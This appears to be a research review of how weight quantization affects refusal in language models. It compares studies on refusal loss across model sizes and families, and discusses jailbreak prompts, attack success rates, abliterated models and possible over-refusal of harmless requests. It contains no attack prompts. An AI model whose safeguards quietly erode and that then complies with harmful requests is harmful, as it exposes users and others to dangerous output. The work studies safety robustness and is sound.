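The number of training tokens may itself be a proxy for changes in the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, so a late checkpoint has been trained on more tokens and also with smaller updates. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that earlier studies confused these two effects.

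Their best natural example is SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model whose developers held the learning rate constant for about ten trillion tokens before lowering it. The error from 4-bit quantization rose quickly at the start of training, stayed roughly level for trillions of tokens, and jumped when the learning rate fell.

They then trained their own 160-million-parameter model and lowered the learning rate at several points between 12 and 100 billion tokens. The 4-bit error was about the same after each decay, even though some versions had been trained on several times more text than others. They also repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment with two model sizes. With the original cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually throughout training, quantization error rose with the number of tokens, as it had in the original experiment. With a constant rate followed by a short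 decay, the error rose more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and not at all in a 160-million-parameter one.

This is good evidence that token count alone doesn't determine fragility, but it doesn't show that tokens have no effect, since error still grew in the 70M model under the new schedule. Kumar and colleagues also tried a linear schedule on their 30M model and found that more tokens still did more damage, though a linear schedule lowers the learning rate too. The controlled experiments on both sides used models far smaller than any chat model in use.

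Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues suggest that curvature is the cause. When the learning rate fell in their runs, the loss around the final weights became more sharply curved, so moving the weights a given distance increased the loss more. Higher learning rates led to flatter regions and smaller quantization errors, sometimes without reducing quality at full precision.

A small model trained on many tokens may therefore be fragile because of its training recipe. In OLMo2, a family of open models from 1B to 32B, the final 7B, 13B and 32B models average the weights of several training runs, but the 1B model comes from a single run. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that averaging substantially lowered 3-bit error, so comparing the finished 1B and 32B models would overstate the effect of size.

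Training after pretraining also affects quantization error. In SmolLM3, the 3-bit error fell when the developers trained the model on longer texts, rose sharply after a stage of training on reasoning data, and fell again during supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. Two chat models with the same size and token count could therefore differ in quantization error because of their later training alone.

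### How rounding errors grow from layer to layer

Size could still help directly if larger models handle rounding errors better as they compute. To test this, Zhou and colleagues compared the activations of each quantized Qwen3 model with those of its 16-bit original. They described the growth of error through the layers as

R_(l+1) ≈ G_l · R_l + Q_l.

R_l is the energy (the sum of squares) of the error that reaches layer *l*, divided by the energy of the correct signal. Q_l is the new error that the layer's own rounded weights introduce. G_l is the gain. The layer amplifies the error it receives if G_l is above 1 and damps it if G_l is below 1.

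Small differences in gain compound across layers. Suppose that each of 28 layers adds an error ratio of 0.01. The final ratio is 0.28 if every layer has a gain of 1. If the gain is 1.1 instead, the final ratio is 1.34, nearly five times as large, and the error is larger than the signal.

When quantized to 3 bits with GPTQ, the smaller Qwen3 models amplified errors through a long stretch of middle layers, while the larger ones mostly passed errors on unchanged or damped them slightly. The larger models also tended to add less new error in each layer. Both tendencies would explain why they keep more accuracy at 3 bits.

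The evidence for the gain is weaker than it looks, however, because Zhou and colleagues calculated it from total energy, which a few very active channels can dominate. When they pooled total energy over all layers and used it to predict which of two model sizes would retain more accuracy, the prediction was right 47.7% of the time, no better than chance. Measures based on typical channels were right 88% to 89% of the time, and by those measures the larger models did accumulate less error in most layers. The study also shows only that error and damage are correlated, and the researchers leave causation to later work.

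*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a contrary result from quantizing only the retrieval heads, the attention components that fetch information from earlier in the text, to 4 bits. In both suites of models tested, a greater share of the damage reached the output in the larger models. Larger models may cope well with small errors spread across all their weights but be worse at compensating for damage to a particular component. If refusal depends on a few components, this weakness could matter more than their tolerance of widespread small errors.

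### When the computation itself breaks

The formula for accumulating error assumes that each layer still does roughly its original job. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, Zhou, Cao and colleagues argue that this assumption fails in ordinary 2-bit GPTQ builds. They tested factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

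At 4 bits, the researchers found what they call signal degradation. When Llama-3.1-8B got a fact wrong, the correct answer usually remained among its top few candidates. The same layers and token positions mattered as in the 16-bit model, and restoring correct activations at the right position recovered the answer. At 2 bits, they found what they call computation collapse. The correct answer fell thousands of places down the list, the model tended to produce common words such as "the", and restoring the same activations no longer helped.

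The collapse begins early in the network. One experiment tested facts that both the 16-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B recalled correctly, quantizing only the first few layers to 2 bits and leaving the rest at 16. Accuracy fell from 100% to 65.5% with one layer quantized, to 41.7% with two, and to 2.5% with six, although the other 26 layers were intact.

The two kinds of failure also respond differently to repair. For facts that the 4-bit builds had got wrong, one repair kept the most sensitive weights or layers at higher precision and amplified the model's most confident layer. It recovered 64% to 81% of the answers, depending on the model. These figures somewhat overstate the repair's effect, because accuracy on these facts started at zero by construction and almost any change would recover a few. But similar protection failed at 2 bits, as did an established method for correcting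 quantization error without retraining.

Zhou and colleagues stress that bit width doesn't strictly determine which of the two failures occurs, since a better 2-bit method may only degrade a model and a poor 3-bit one may make it collapse. All four of their models have between seven and nine billion parameters, so the study can't show whether size delays the collapse. But it offers a reason the advantage of larger Qwen3 models disappears in 2-bit GPTQ builds: once the early layers stop working, the extra capacity in later layers has nothing useful to process. Because a collapsed model can neither refuse nor comply, comparing sizes is likely to be more informative at 3 bits, or at 2 bits with a method that leaves the model coherent.

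### From average loss to refusal

Perplexity is a good summary of general ability. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer found a correlation of −0.94 between perplexity and average benchmark accuracy across their experiments. But that correlation covers models of very different sizes and quality, so it is little help in predicting whether a particular behaviour survives in a given quantized model.

*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested whether small models in GGUF formats could still define words. Damage generally began at higher bit widths in smaller models, which fits the pattern for perplexity. In the smallest model, 3-bit quantization reduced performance by 47.3% on rare words but by a statistically insignificant 2.9% on common words, a difference that an average can hide.

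Refusal could be an even more extreme case. Suppose that a 1,000-token text contains one point where the model must choose between refusing and complying, and that rounding cuts the probability of the refusing token from 95% to 5%. The log-probability of that token falls by about 3, so if nothing else changes, the average loss rises by 0.003, a tenth of what Kurt measured for Q4_K_M. The Wikipedia text that researchers normally use to measure perplexity contains no such choice.

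If less rounding error reaches the output of a larger model, its refusal margins should also shift less. It should then keep more of its refusal than a smaller model that started with equally wide margins, but the perplexity evidence doesn't show that the margins are equally wide. A large model with narrow margins could lose more refusal than a small one with wide margins, even if its perplexity hardly changes.

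## Whether larger models also keep more of their refusal

The best evidence that size protects refusal comes from Kadadekar, who tested six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion parameters. Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B) and Qwen2.5 (1.5B and 7B) allow comparisons within a family, and the other two models are Mistral-7B and phi-2. Kadadekar ran them in GGUF formats from Q8_0 down to Q2_K and in 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds, for a total of 51 combinations of model and format, including baselines. The baseline is the 16-bit version for the four smaller models and the 8-bit Q8_0 build for the two 7B models.

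Kadadekar wanted to know whether developers could skip safety tests for builds that still do well on ordinary tasks. In ten of the 51 combinations, refusal fell by more than ten points while BERTScore, a measure of how closely a model's text matches a reference answer, rose or fell by no more than about two points. Kadadekar also correlated 36 pairs of quality and safety measures within each model, and every pair had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. A larger model's better scores on ordinary tasks are therefore a poor guide to whether it will still refuse.

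### Losses in 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds

Seven of the ten combinations were AWQ or GPTQ builds. Llama-3.2-1B lost 62 points of refusal under AWQ and 68 under GPTQ, while Llama-3.2-3B lost 23 and 21.

Kadadekar names Google's language model Gemma 3 12B as the main judge of refusal. But the published refusal losses match the phrase-matching figures in Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiments. That report has no named author and was not peer reviewed, but for most builds it gives refusal rates measured by both phrase matching and a judge model. Each rate is based on 220 prompts, apparently 100 AdvBench requests and 120 jailbreak prompts.

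The table gives baseline refusal in percent and refusal loss in points, with the models in order of size.

| Model | Baseline, phrases | AWQ loss | GPTQ loss | Baseline, judge | AWQ loss | GPTQ loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 93.6 | 61.8 | 68.2 | 100.0 | 37.4 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 84.1 | 24.5 | 47.7 | 91.8 | 16.4 | 29.5 |
| phi-2 (2.8B) | 58.6 | no build | 55.5 | 70.0 | no build | 28.1 |
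| Llama-3.2-3B | 76.4 | 22.7 | 20.9 | 100.0 | 22.7 | 21.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6 | 15.9 | 12.3 | 91.3 | not listed | not listed |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.2 | 14 | 19 | 99.8 | not listed | not listed |

When refusal is measured by phrase matching, the loss under AWQ shrinks with each increase in model size, from 62 points for the smallest model to 14 for the largest. Larger models also tend to lose less refusal under GPTQ, though the trend is slightly less consistent.

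The Llama pair is the strongest evidence that larger models keep more of their refusal. The 1B model's refusal rate fell 14.7 points more than the 3B model's under AWQ and 22.5 points more under GPTQ. By the judge's labels, both models refused every request at 16 bits, so unequal baselines can't explain these gaps. With 220 prompts per build, the standard error of each gap is a little over four points, so sampling error is also an unlikely explanation.

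The comparison between the two Qwen models is less clear. Under AWQ, the refusal rate measured by phrase matching fell about ten percentage points more for the 1.5B model than for the 7B model, but the 1.5B model also started from a lower baseline. In log-odds, both fell by about 1.3. Under GPTQ, the smaller model lost more in both percentage points and log-odds.

### Mistral-7B doesn't fit the order

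Mistral-7B's losses look small partly because the phrase detector missed most of its baseline refusals. Mistral tends to decline in hedged wording that the phrase list lacks. The detector found refusals in 23.6% of the baseline replies, while the judge found them in 91.3%, so the loss measured by phrase matching could be at most 23.6 percentage points.

Kadadekar also gives the largest change in judged refusal for each method, 56.8 points under AWQ and 51.4 under GPTQ. None of the four smaller models changed that much, so both figures must come from a 7B model. Mistral is the more likely source, because Qwen2.5-7B still refused about 79% of the prompts under AWQ even by phrase matching, and the judge counted more refusals than phrase matching did in every build for which Banterhearts lists both.

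If this inference is right, AWQ cut Mistral-7B's refusal rate from about 91% to about 35%. That loss of about 56 points is larger than the 37 points Llama-3.2-1B lost by the same measure, even though Mistral-7B has almost six times as many parameters. The order by size across families would then be an artefact of phrase matching, although the gap between the two Llama models would remain.

### Did rounding cause all of the loss?

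Something other than rounding may have caused some of the AWQ and GPTQ losses. The 16-bit and GGUF builds ran in Ollama, whereas the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in the Transformers library. The judge also seems to have changed, from Qwen2.5-7B for the first set of runs, which included the Llama baselines, to Gemma 3 12B for the AWQ and GPTQ runs.

The quality scores give another reason for doubt. When GPTQ cut Llama-3.2-1B's refusals, the model's BERTScore rose by 8.5 points and its ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference text, rose by 27.3. Banterhearts attributes this to a complying model writing longer, more fluent text than one that refuses. But Kadadekar measured quality on separate, ordinary tasks such as summarization and question answering, where lost refusals should make little difference. It's hard to see how rounding the weights could bring a model's summaries so much closer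 to the reference texts. A difference in how the two programs format a prompt or end a reply seems at least as plausible.

Even small differences of this kind could affect refusal. Chat models learn to refuse within a chat format, a set of markers that separates the user's message from the reply. Park, Kim and Lee's *Quantization breaks the format* (2026), which Kaya cites, links safety failures in on-device models to this format. However, it concerns the effect of compressing the weights, not of changing the software.

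A 16-bit run in Transformers would show how much of the loss came from rounding, but Banterhearts doesn't report one. The GGUF builds, which ran in the same program as their baselines, lost far less. In Q4_K_M, judged refusal fell by half a percentage point in Llama-3.2-1B and not at all in the 3B model. Banterhearts lists Q4_K_M at 4.85 bits per weight and AWQ and GPTQ at about 4, so the Q4_K_M builds also had more precision. But even in Q3_K_S, at a listed 3.5 bits, Llama-3.2-1B refused 96.4% of the prompts by the judge's labels, compared with 55.7% in GPTQ.

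These problems affect both Llama models alike, so there is still evidence that the larger one kept more of its refusal. But they make it less certain what caused the loss of refusal.

### Internal measurements that failed to pick out the dangerous builds

If larger models keep more refusal because less rounding error reaches the parts that control it, we might be able to measure this inside the models. Kadadekar compared the six 16-bit models with their eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds on four such measurements, to test whether any could identify the builds that had lost refusal but not quality.

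The change in first-token entropy, a measure of uncertainty about how the reply will begin, did not separate those builds from the others (p = 0.61). Changes in the models' prediction confidence did not separate them either.

The refusal direction turned by less than about 14 degrees in every build, even in Llama-3.2-1B under GPTQ, with a cosine similarity to the original direction above 0.97. This doesn't show that the direction was working normally, because cosine similarity doesn't measure length. A harmful request could push the activations much less far along the same direction without changing the cosine similarity. Kadadekar suggests measuring the magnitude in future work.

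For the last test, Kadadekar took the 5% of neurons in each layer whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Quantization introduced 1.39 times as much error into these neurons as into the others, a highly significant difference. But the ratio was about the same in the dangerous builds as in the rest (p = 0.98), so greater error in these neurons may be necessary for refusal to fail but evidently isn't enough.

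With only 17 copies, the analysis could have missed a moderate relationship. Kadadekar also did not test one possible explanation of a size effect, that larger models have less error in the relevant neurons.

The wording of refusals was a better indicator. Across all the quantized builds, the ones that lost more refusal also began their remaining refusals in more varied ways, with a correlation of −0.78 between the change in refusal and the share of unique openings. Kadadekar combined four measures of wording into a screening score that flagged all ten dangerous builds, but the score's weights and thresholds come from the same data. Part of the correlation may also come from the phrase detector, which misses more refusals as their wording becomes more varied.

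### The same models at 3 and 2 bits

In the lower GGUF formats, the apparent effect of size depends heavily on who or what labels the replies. As measured by phrase matching, Q2_K lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3.2-1B by 56.8 points but raised that of the 3B model by 16. It lowered the rate by 50.0 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and by 12.3 for Qwen2.5-7B.

Most of this difference disappears under the judge's labels. The 1B Llama lost 2.3 points and the 3B Llama lost none, while the 1.5B Qwen lost 8.9 points and the 7B Qwen lost 3.7. The gap between the Qwen models is 5.2 points with a standard error of about 3.4, which is too uncertain to count as evidence of a size effect. In log-odds, the 7B Qwen lost more than the 1.5B, but its figure is very unstable because its baseline was 99.8%.

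The judge may be wrong. Banterhearts suggests that some of the Q2_K output is garbled, so the judge may have counted broken replies as refusals, while phrase matching counted them as compliance. No one checked these replies by hand. Llama-3.2-1B's true loss of refusal could lie anywhere between the two figures, and without a separate count of incoherent replies, we can't say how much of it was harmful compliance.

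This uncertainty extends to Kadadekar's list of dangerous builds. Qwen2.5-7B in Q2_K is on the list because it lost 12 points by phrase matching, and Llama-3.2-1B in Q3_K_S because it lost 13.6. According to Banterhearts' judge figures, both lost less than four points. Kadadekar had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 replies, and reports that the two judges agreed on 89.9% of them and that all ten builds stayed on the list after the relabeling. That is hard to reconcile with the judge figures for these two builds.

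The Q3_K_S results only slightly support the idea that larger models keep more of their refusal. According to the judge, Llama-3.2-1B lost about eight refusals out of 220 and the 3B model lost none, a difference that is small but probably not due to chance. Also according to the judge, both Qwen models refused slightly more often than at baseline. By phrase matching, the larger Qwen model's refusal rate fell by 8.6 points, while the smaller one's rose by half a point.

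A higher refusal rate isn't always an improvement, either. By phrase matching, Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate rose from 76% at 16 bits to 95% in Q3_K_S, while the judge's figure stayed at 100%. If the model did become more likely to refuse, it may also have refused more harmless requests, which Kadadekar did not test. Abbas and colleagues found that an average can hide such changes. Across their eight small models, NF4 barely changed the overall share of safe prompts refused, from 18.6% to 19.1%, but it raised the share by 5.2 points in Llama-3.2-1B and lowered it by 7.2 points in SmolLM2-360M.

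### Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters

In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3 on SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and used a language model to judge whether each reply fulfilled the request. They quantized the models with AWQ and two simpler integer formats, INT8 and INT4. For the smaller model, they also counted incoherent replies, defined as those in which more than 30% of the three-word sequences were repeats.

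| Build | 1.7B, fulfilled (%) | 1.7B, incoherent (%) | 4B, fulfilled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 56.7 | 3.1 | 14.7 |
| INT8 | 59.8 | 3.8 | 13.3 |
| AWQ | 60.2 | 7.6 | 11.0 |
| INT4 | 77.6 | 42.0 | 19.0 |

Under INT4, the share of fulfilled requests rose by 20.9 percentage points in the 1.7B model and by 4.3 in the 4B model. At first sight, this is good evidence that larger models keep more of their refusal, and the 4B model's increase is also smaller in log-odds.

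Most of the apparent size effect seems to come from the smaller model's loss of coherence and from a judge that counted many incoherent replies as fulfilling the request. At INT4, 42% of the 1.7B model's replies were incoherent, so at most 58% can have been both coherent and harmful, compared with at least 53.6% at 16 bits. Coherent compliance therefore rose by no more than 4.4 points, about the same as the total rise in the 4B model, and may well have fallen. However, the test for incoherence is crude, and a repetitive reply can still contain something harmful.

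AWQ produced smaller changes, a rise of 3.6 points in the 1.7B model and a fall of 3.7 points in the 4B model. The difference between these changes, about seven points, has a standard error of 4.3 points. The researchers used 450 requests for the smaller model and 300 for the larger, ran each benchmark once and gave no confidence intervals.

The two models also failed at different tasks. INT4 hurt the 1.7B model most on tests where it had to write an answer. Its score fell from 41.5% to 9.2% on a programming test and from 42.6% to 23.2% on MMLU-Pro, a hard knowledge test. Its scores moved by about five points or less on four multiple-choice tests that only required it to rank given answers.

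The 4B model's failure was less obvious. It followed clear instructions almost as well in INT4 (82.3%) as at 16 bits (83.3%), but it went along with 53.7% of deceptive requests, up from 42.7%. That increase was more than twice the rise in fulfilled requests on SORRY-Bench. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that subtle, morally ambiguous requests are more sensitive to quantization than blatant ones. If so, a larger model that passes a test of blatant requests may still refuse fewer subtle ones than it did before quantization, and users are less likely to notice the change because the model remains coherent.

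Agnihotri and colleagues also cite *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024) by Hong, Duan and colleagues, an early study which found that compression affects different aspects of alignment unevenly. Hong and colleagues compared compressed larger models with smaller ones. This helps someone choose a model for a fixed amount of memory, but it doesn't measure which model loses more refusal, and the safer choice for that memory isn't always the model size that loses less. By Banterhearts' figures, Llama-3.2-3B in GPTQ needs roughly 1.6 GB for its weights and refused 78.2% of the harmful prompts, according to the judge. The 1B model in Q8_0 needs about 1.3 GB and refused all of them. The larger model lost less refusal at 4 bits, but the smaller one at 8 bits was the safer choice for that amount of memory. The difference disappears with the 3B model in Q4_K_M, which needs about 1.9 GB.

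### A 27-billion-parameter model below 3 bits

*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026), the study behind the article on compressed models cited at the start, reports the strongest result for a larger model. Qwen3.6-27B refused 98% of directly harmful requests at every quantized level, down to a nominal 1 bit. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test was stable down to the 2-bit build, then fell from 95.2% to 87.7% at the nominal 1-bit level.

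Ferrara calculated the precision of each build by dividing the total stored size of its weights by its number of parameters, instead of relying on its name. The build labelled 4-bit averaged 5.24 bits per weight, and the one labelled 2-bit averaged 2.79. In the 2-bit build, the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's weights, averaged 2.14 bits, while the attention layers averaged 3.55 and the output layer 4.53. Two other builds averaged 2.13 and 1.13 bits per weight, and each used the same precision in all its main parts.

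These measurements describe storage reliably, and they show that a large model can keep refusing at well under 3 bits per weight, but not that its size is the reason. Ferrara did not test a smaller Qwen3.6 model in the same formats, and the other models he names, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B, come from different families. The two lowest-bit builds also probably involved more than plain rounding, since ordinary 2-bit GPTQ left even a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 with less than a tenth of its accuracy.

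The steady 98% may also reflect a ceiling effect on blunt requests. Qwen2.5-1.5B, with about one-eighteenth as many parameters, refused 99% of AdvBench requests in NF4, so a small model can also reach a rate this high.

### Comparisons within one family

The table below lists the comparisons between two sizes of model from the same family. It gives the judge's figures where both models have them, because phrase matching misses too many refusals. For Qwen3, the baseline is the share of requests the model did not fulfil, and the loss is the fall in that share. The NF4 results come from Abbas and colleagues, the Qwen3 results from Agnihotri and colleagues, and the rest from Banterhearts.

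| Bit width | Method | Pair | Measure | Baselines (%) | Loss, smaller model | Loss, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | AWQ | Llama-3.2 1B / 3B | judge | 100 / 100 | 37.4 | 22.7 |
| 4 | GPTQ | Llama-3.2 1B / 3B | judge | 100 / 100 | 44.3 | 21.8 |
| 4 | Q4_K_M | Llama-3.2 1B / 3B | judge | 100 / 100 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 4 | AWQ | Qwen2.5 1.5B / 7B | phrases | 84.1 / 93.2 | 24.5 | 14 |
| 4 | GPTQ | Qwen2.5 1.5B / 7B | phrases | 84.1 / 93.2 | 47.7 | 19 |
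| 4 | Q4_K_M | Qwen2.5 1.5B / 7B | judge | 91.8 / 99.8 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | NF4 | Qwen2.5 0.5B / 1.5B | phrases | 91.5 / 99.8 | −1.0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | NF4 | SmolLM2 360M / 1.7B | phrases | 14.4 / 63.1 | 9.8 | 18.5 |
| 4 | AWQ | Qwen3 1.7B / 4B | judge | 43.3 / 85.3 | 3.6 | −3.7 |
| 4 | INT4 | Qwen3 1.7B / 4B | judge | 43.3 / 85.3 | 20.9 | 4.3 |
| 3 | Q3_K_S | Llama-3.2 1B / 3B | judge | 100 / 100 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
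| 3 | Q3_K_S | Qwen2.5 1.5B / 7B | judge | 91.8 / 99.8 | −1.8 | −0.2 |
| 2 | Q2_K | Llama-3.2 1B / 3B | judge | 100 / 100 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| 2 | Q2_K | Qwen2.5 1.5B / 7B | judge | 91.8 / 99.8 | 8.9 | 3.7 |

The larger model lost less refusal in eleven of the fourteen rows, but the evidence is weaker than that count suggests. Nine of the eleven rows come from the same two pairs of Llama and Qwen2.5 models, several of the gaps are within sampling error, and incoherent replies probably account for most of the INT4 gap in Qwen3. SmolLM2 is the only clear case in which the larger model lost more, and its unequal baselines could explain that result.

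Only four rows are below 4 bits, and all four come from Banterhearts' unreviewed experiments. They use GGUF formats that keep some weights at higher precision, so none tests plain rounding to 3 or 2 bits. The largest model in any row has 7.6 billion parameters, and no pair comes from Mistral or Gemma. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) covered models with up to 72 billion parameters and found no bit width safe for all of them, but it quantized the cache rather than the weights.

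## How much Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models of similar size differ

None of the within-family comparisons includes Mistral or Gemma. Researchers comparing these families with Llama and Qwen need models of similar size, and they usually choose ones with 7 to 9 billion parameters. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024), a study of how random changes to a prompt weaken refusal, tested quantization only on 7B and 8B models for this reason. Of the families in that study, only Llama, Phi and Qwen had explicit safety training, so refusal probably differed between families before quantization.

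Families can differ in baseline refusal, in refusal loss or in both, and the two need separate comparisons.

### Most 4-bit builds lose little

*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tested nine chat models from six families at 16 bits, in 8-bit GPTQ and in 4-bit AWQ. It also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, and collected about 2,000 replies for each combination. Six judge models labelled the replies to measure attack success, the share of attempts in which the model did what a harmful prompt asked.

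In seven of the nine models, 4-bit AWQ left attack success unchanged or lowered it. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, where it rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Part of that jump reflects SmolLM3's higher baseline, since it was already the most compliant of the nine at 16 bits. Its log-odds of attack success rose by 0.91, and the same shift would take a model from 2% to only 4.8%. The baseline can't explain the whole jump, though, because most of the other models didn't shift in that direction. SmolLM3's weights may also be unusually sensitive to quantization, as Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues saw its quantization error jump when the learning rate fell.

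Raising the temperature made the weaker models much less consistent. At a temperature of 1, Prasad and Pal's measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0%, even where average attack success had changed little. The effects of temperature and quantization were mostly not additive. But a family comparison that samples one reply per prompt at a high temperature will still be noisy, and many studies avoid this by always taking the most likely token.

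These results are hard to reconcile with Kadadekar's, in which AWQ builds lost between 14 and 62 points of refusal as measured by phrase matching. If AWQ itself caused losses that large, attack success should have risen in more than two of the nine models. This makes it more likely that the switch from Ollama to Transformers caused much of Kadadekar's loss. The prompts could also matter, because more than half of Kadadekar's were apparently jailbreaks, which models may refuse by a narrower margin.

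### Baselines differ more than losses

Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 450 harmful medical requests from MedSafetyBench, which covers nine principles of medical ethics. They identified refusals by keyword search. At 16 bits, refusal rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9% across the models. Quantizing the models to 4 bits with GPTQ changed these rates much less. The largest drop was 6.6 points, in Qwen2.5-7B.

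Two of the five models had no instruction tuning, which widens the range. Meditron-7B (10.2%) is Llama 2 with further pretraining on medical text, and BioMistral-7B (30.9%) is Mistral with similar further pretraining. The other three were chat models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Med42-8B, a medical model built on Llama 3. They refused between 37% and 75% of the requests, so even among chat models the spread was nearly six times the largest loss. Meditron and Med42 both belong to the Llama family, yet their baselines differ by at least 27 points.

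A single model's baseline refusal rate also varies with the test. Qwen2.5-7B refused 37.3% of the medical requests but 93.2% of Kadadekar's prompts by phrase matching. That gap is wider than the one between the three chat models on the medical set. Some of it may come from differences between the two word lists, and the medical requests are probably also less blatant.

The difference between two families can also depend on the prompts. Kharinaev and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on two sets of unsafe questions, using Google's Gemma 2 27B as the judge. On XSafety, a broad public set, the 16-bit Llama model gave safe replies 93.8% of the time and the 16-bit Mistral model 91.1%. The researchers then kept only the questions that GPT-4o rated more than 50% likely to make a model decline, and removed poorly written ones by hand. On the remaining 1,067 questions,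 called OpenSafetyMini, Llama scored 93.1% and Mistral 84.8%, which widened the gap from 2.7 percentage points to 8.3.

The judge can rate a reply as safe even when the model doesn't refuse. Kharinaev and colleagues also tested an "abliterated" Llama-3.1-8B, a copy with its refusal directions removed, and the judge still rated 63.3% of its replies to OpenSafetyMini as safe. The drop in safe replies after quantization is therefore probably smaller than the drop in refusals. Removing the refusal directions lowered Llama's share of safe replies by 29.8 points, which gives a rough scale for judging the drops from quantization.

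There are very few results for Gemma at this size. *Q-resafe* (2025) reports 16-bit attack success rates of 9.2% for Gemma-7B-Instruct and 0.3% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, and finds that AWQ quantization raises attack success. Both models are now old. Zhou and colleagues quantized the newer Gemma-2-9B to 4 and 2 bits, but measured factual recall rather than refusal.

### Refusals lost and refusals gained

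Model families can also differ in how many individual refusal decisions change, even when their overall refusal rates stay the same. In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six chat models on 100 harmful prompts, limiting replies to 64 tokens. They compared each 16-bit model with an 8-bit build and a 4-bit NF4 build. In separate runs, they pruned each model by setting the smallest 10% or 20% of its weights to zero and left the rest at full precision.

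For each build, the researchers report the share of prompts whose label changed and the share that went from refusal to compliance, which they call safety erosion. Subtracting erosion from the total gives the refusals that the build gained. There were 100 prompts, so the figures in this table are both counts and percentage points. A negative net loss means that the build refused more.

| Model | NF4: lost | NF4: gained | NF4: net loss | 20% pruned: lost | 20% pruned: gained | 20% pruned: net loss |
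|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 16 | −11 | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 10 | 12 | −2 | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 | 7 | −3 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

Li and colleagues' NF4 results don't support their conclusion that compression systematically degrades safety and that models under four billion parameters suffer severely. Only Gemma-2-2B refused less often overall, by three prompts, which is within sampling error. Llama-3.2-1B, which they describe as severely degraded, refused 11 more prompts overall. The highest figures they quote for small models, 24% of labels changed and 14% erosion, come from pruning Llama-3.2-1B, not from quantizing it.

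Losing particular refusals can still matter, because anyone who sends one of those prompts now gets an answer. Mistral was the least stable of the three larger models, with 18 labels changed, compared with eight for Qwen and six for Llama. The difference between Mistral and Llama is more than twice its standard error. But labels can also change without quantization. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeated prompts with different random seeds and found that 5.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's decisions changed even at a temperature of zero. The two studies count changes differently, but Llama's six changes may reflect little more than ordinary variation.

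The detector is a weak point because it counted any reply containing at least one of nine words or phrases as a refusal. These included "illegal", "dangerous" and "harmful", which also appear in replies that comply and add a warning, so a build that adds more warnings would seem to refuse more.

Abbas and colleagues also tested Llama-3.2-1B in NF4 with 64-token replies, and only 0.8% of its labels changed, compared with 21% here. They used AdvBench, and the model nearly always refused its blunt requests. Gemma-2-2B had the fewest changed labels of the six models here, but Gemma-3-1B had 17.7% of its labels changed in Abbas and colleagues' experiment, far more than the Llama or Qwen models. The two Gemma models are from different generations, so the family name alone would have predicted either result poorly.

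### The four families at 7 to 9 billion parameters

The table below gives the refusal loss in percentage points, with baseline refusal in brackets where the study reports it. Both figures refer to safe replies on OpenSafetyMini for Kharinaev and colleagues, and to failed attacks for *Q-resafe*. Llama means Llama-3.1-8B except in the *Q-resafe* row, and Qwen means Qwen2.5-7B throughout. The Mistral models are different versions of Mistral-7B. An empty cell means none of these studies gives a comparable figure.

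| Bits | Method | Study and measure | Llama | Qwen | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | AWQ | Kharinaev and colleagues, judge | 3.6 (93.1) | | 1.7 (84.8) | |
| 4 | QUIK | Kharinaev and colleagues, judge | −0.2 (93.1) | | 8.4 (84.8) | |
| 4 | QuIP# | Kharinaev and colleagues, judge | 8.6 (93.1) | | 5.3 (84.8) | |
| 4 | GPTQ | Twagirayezu and Mitra, keywords | −2 to −4 (37 to 75) | 6.6 (37.3) | | |
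| 4 | NF4 | Li and colleagues, keywords | −2 | 0 | 0 | |
| 4 | AWQ | Kadadekar, phrases | | 14 (93.2) | 15.9 (23.6) | |
| 4 | GPTQ | Kadadekar, phrases | | 19 (93.2) | 12.3 (23.6) | |
| 4 | AWQ | *Q-resafe*, attack success | above 0 (99.7) | | | above 0 (90.8) |
| 3 | Q3_K_S | Banterhearts, judge | | −0.2 (99.8) | | |
| 2 | QuIP# | Kharinaev and colleagues, judge | 8.8 (93.1) | | 14.7 (84.8) | |
| 2 | AQLM | Kharinaev and colleagues, judge | 4.0 (93.1) | | 6.9 (84.8) | |
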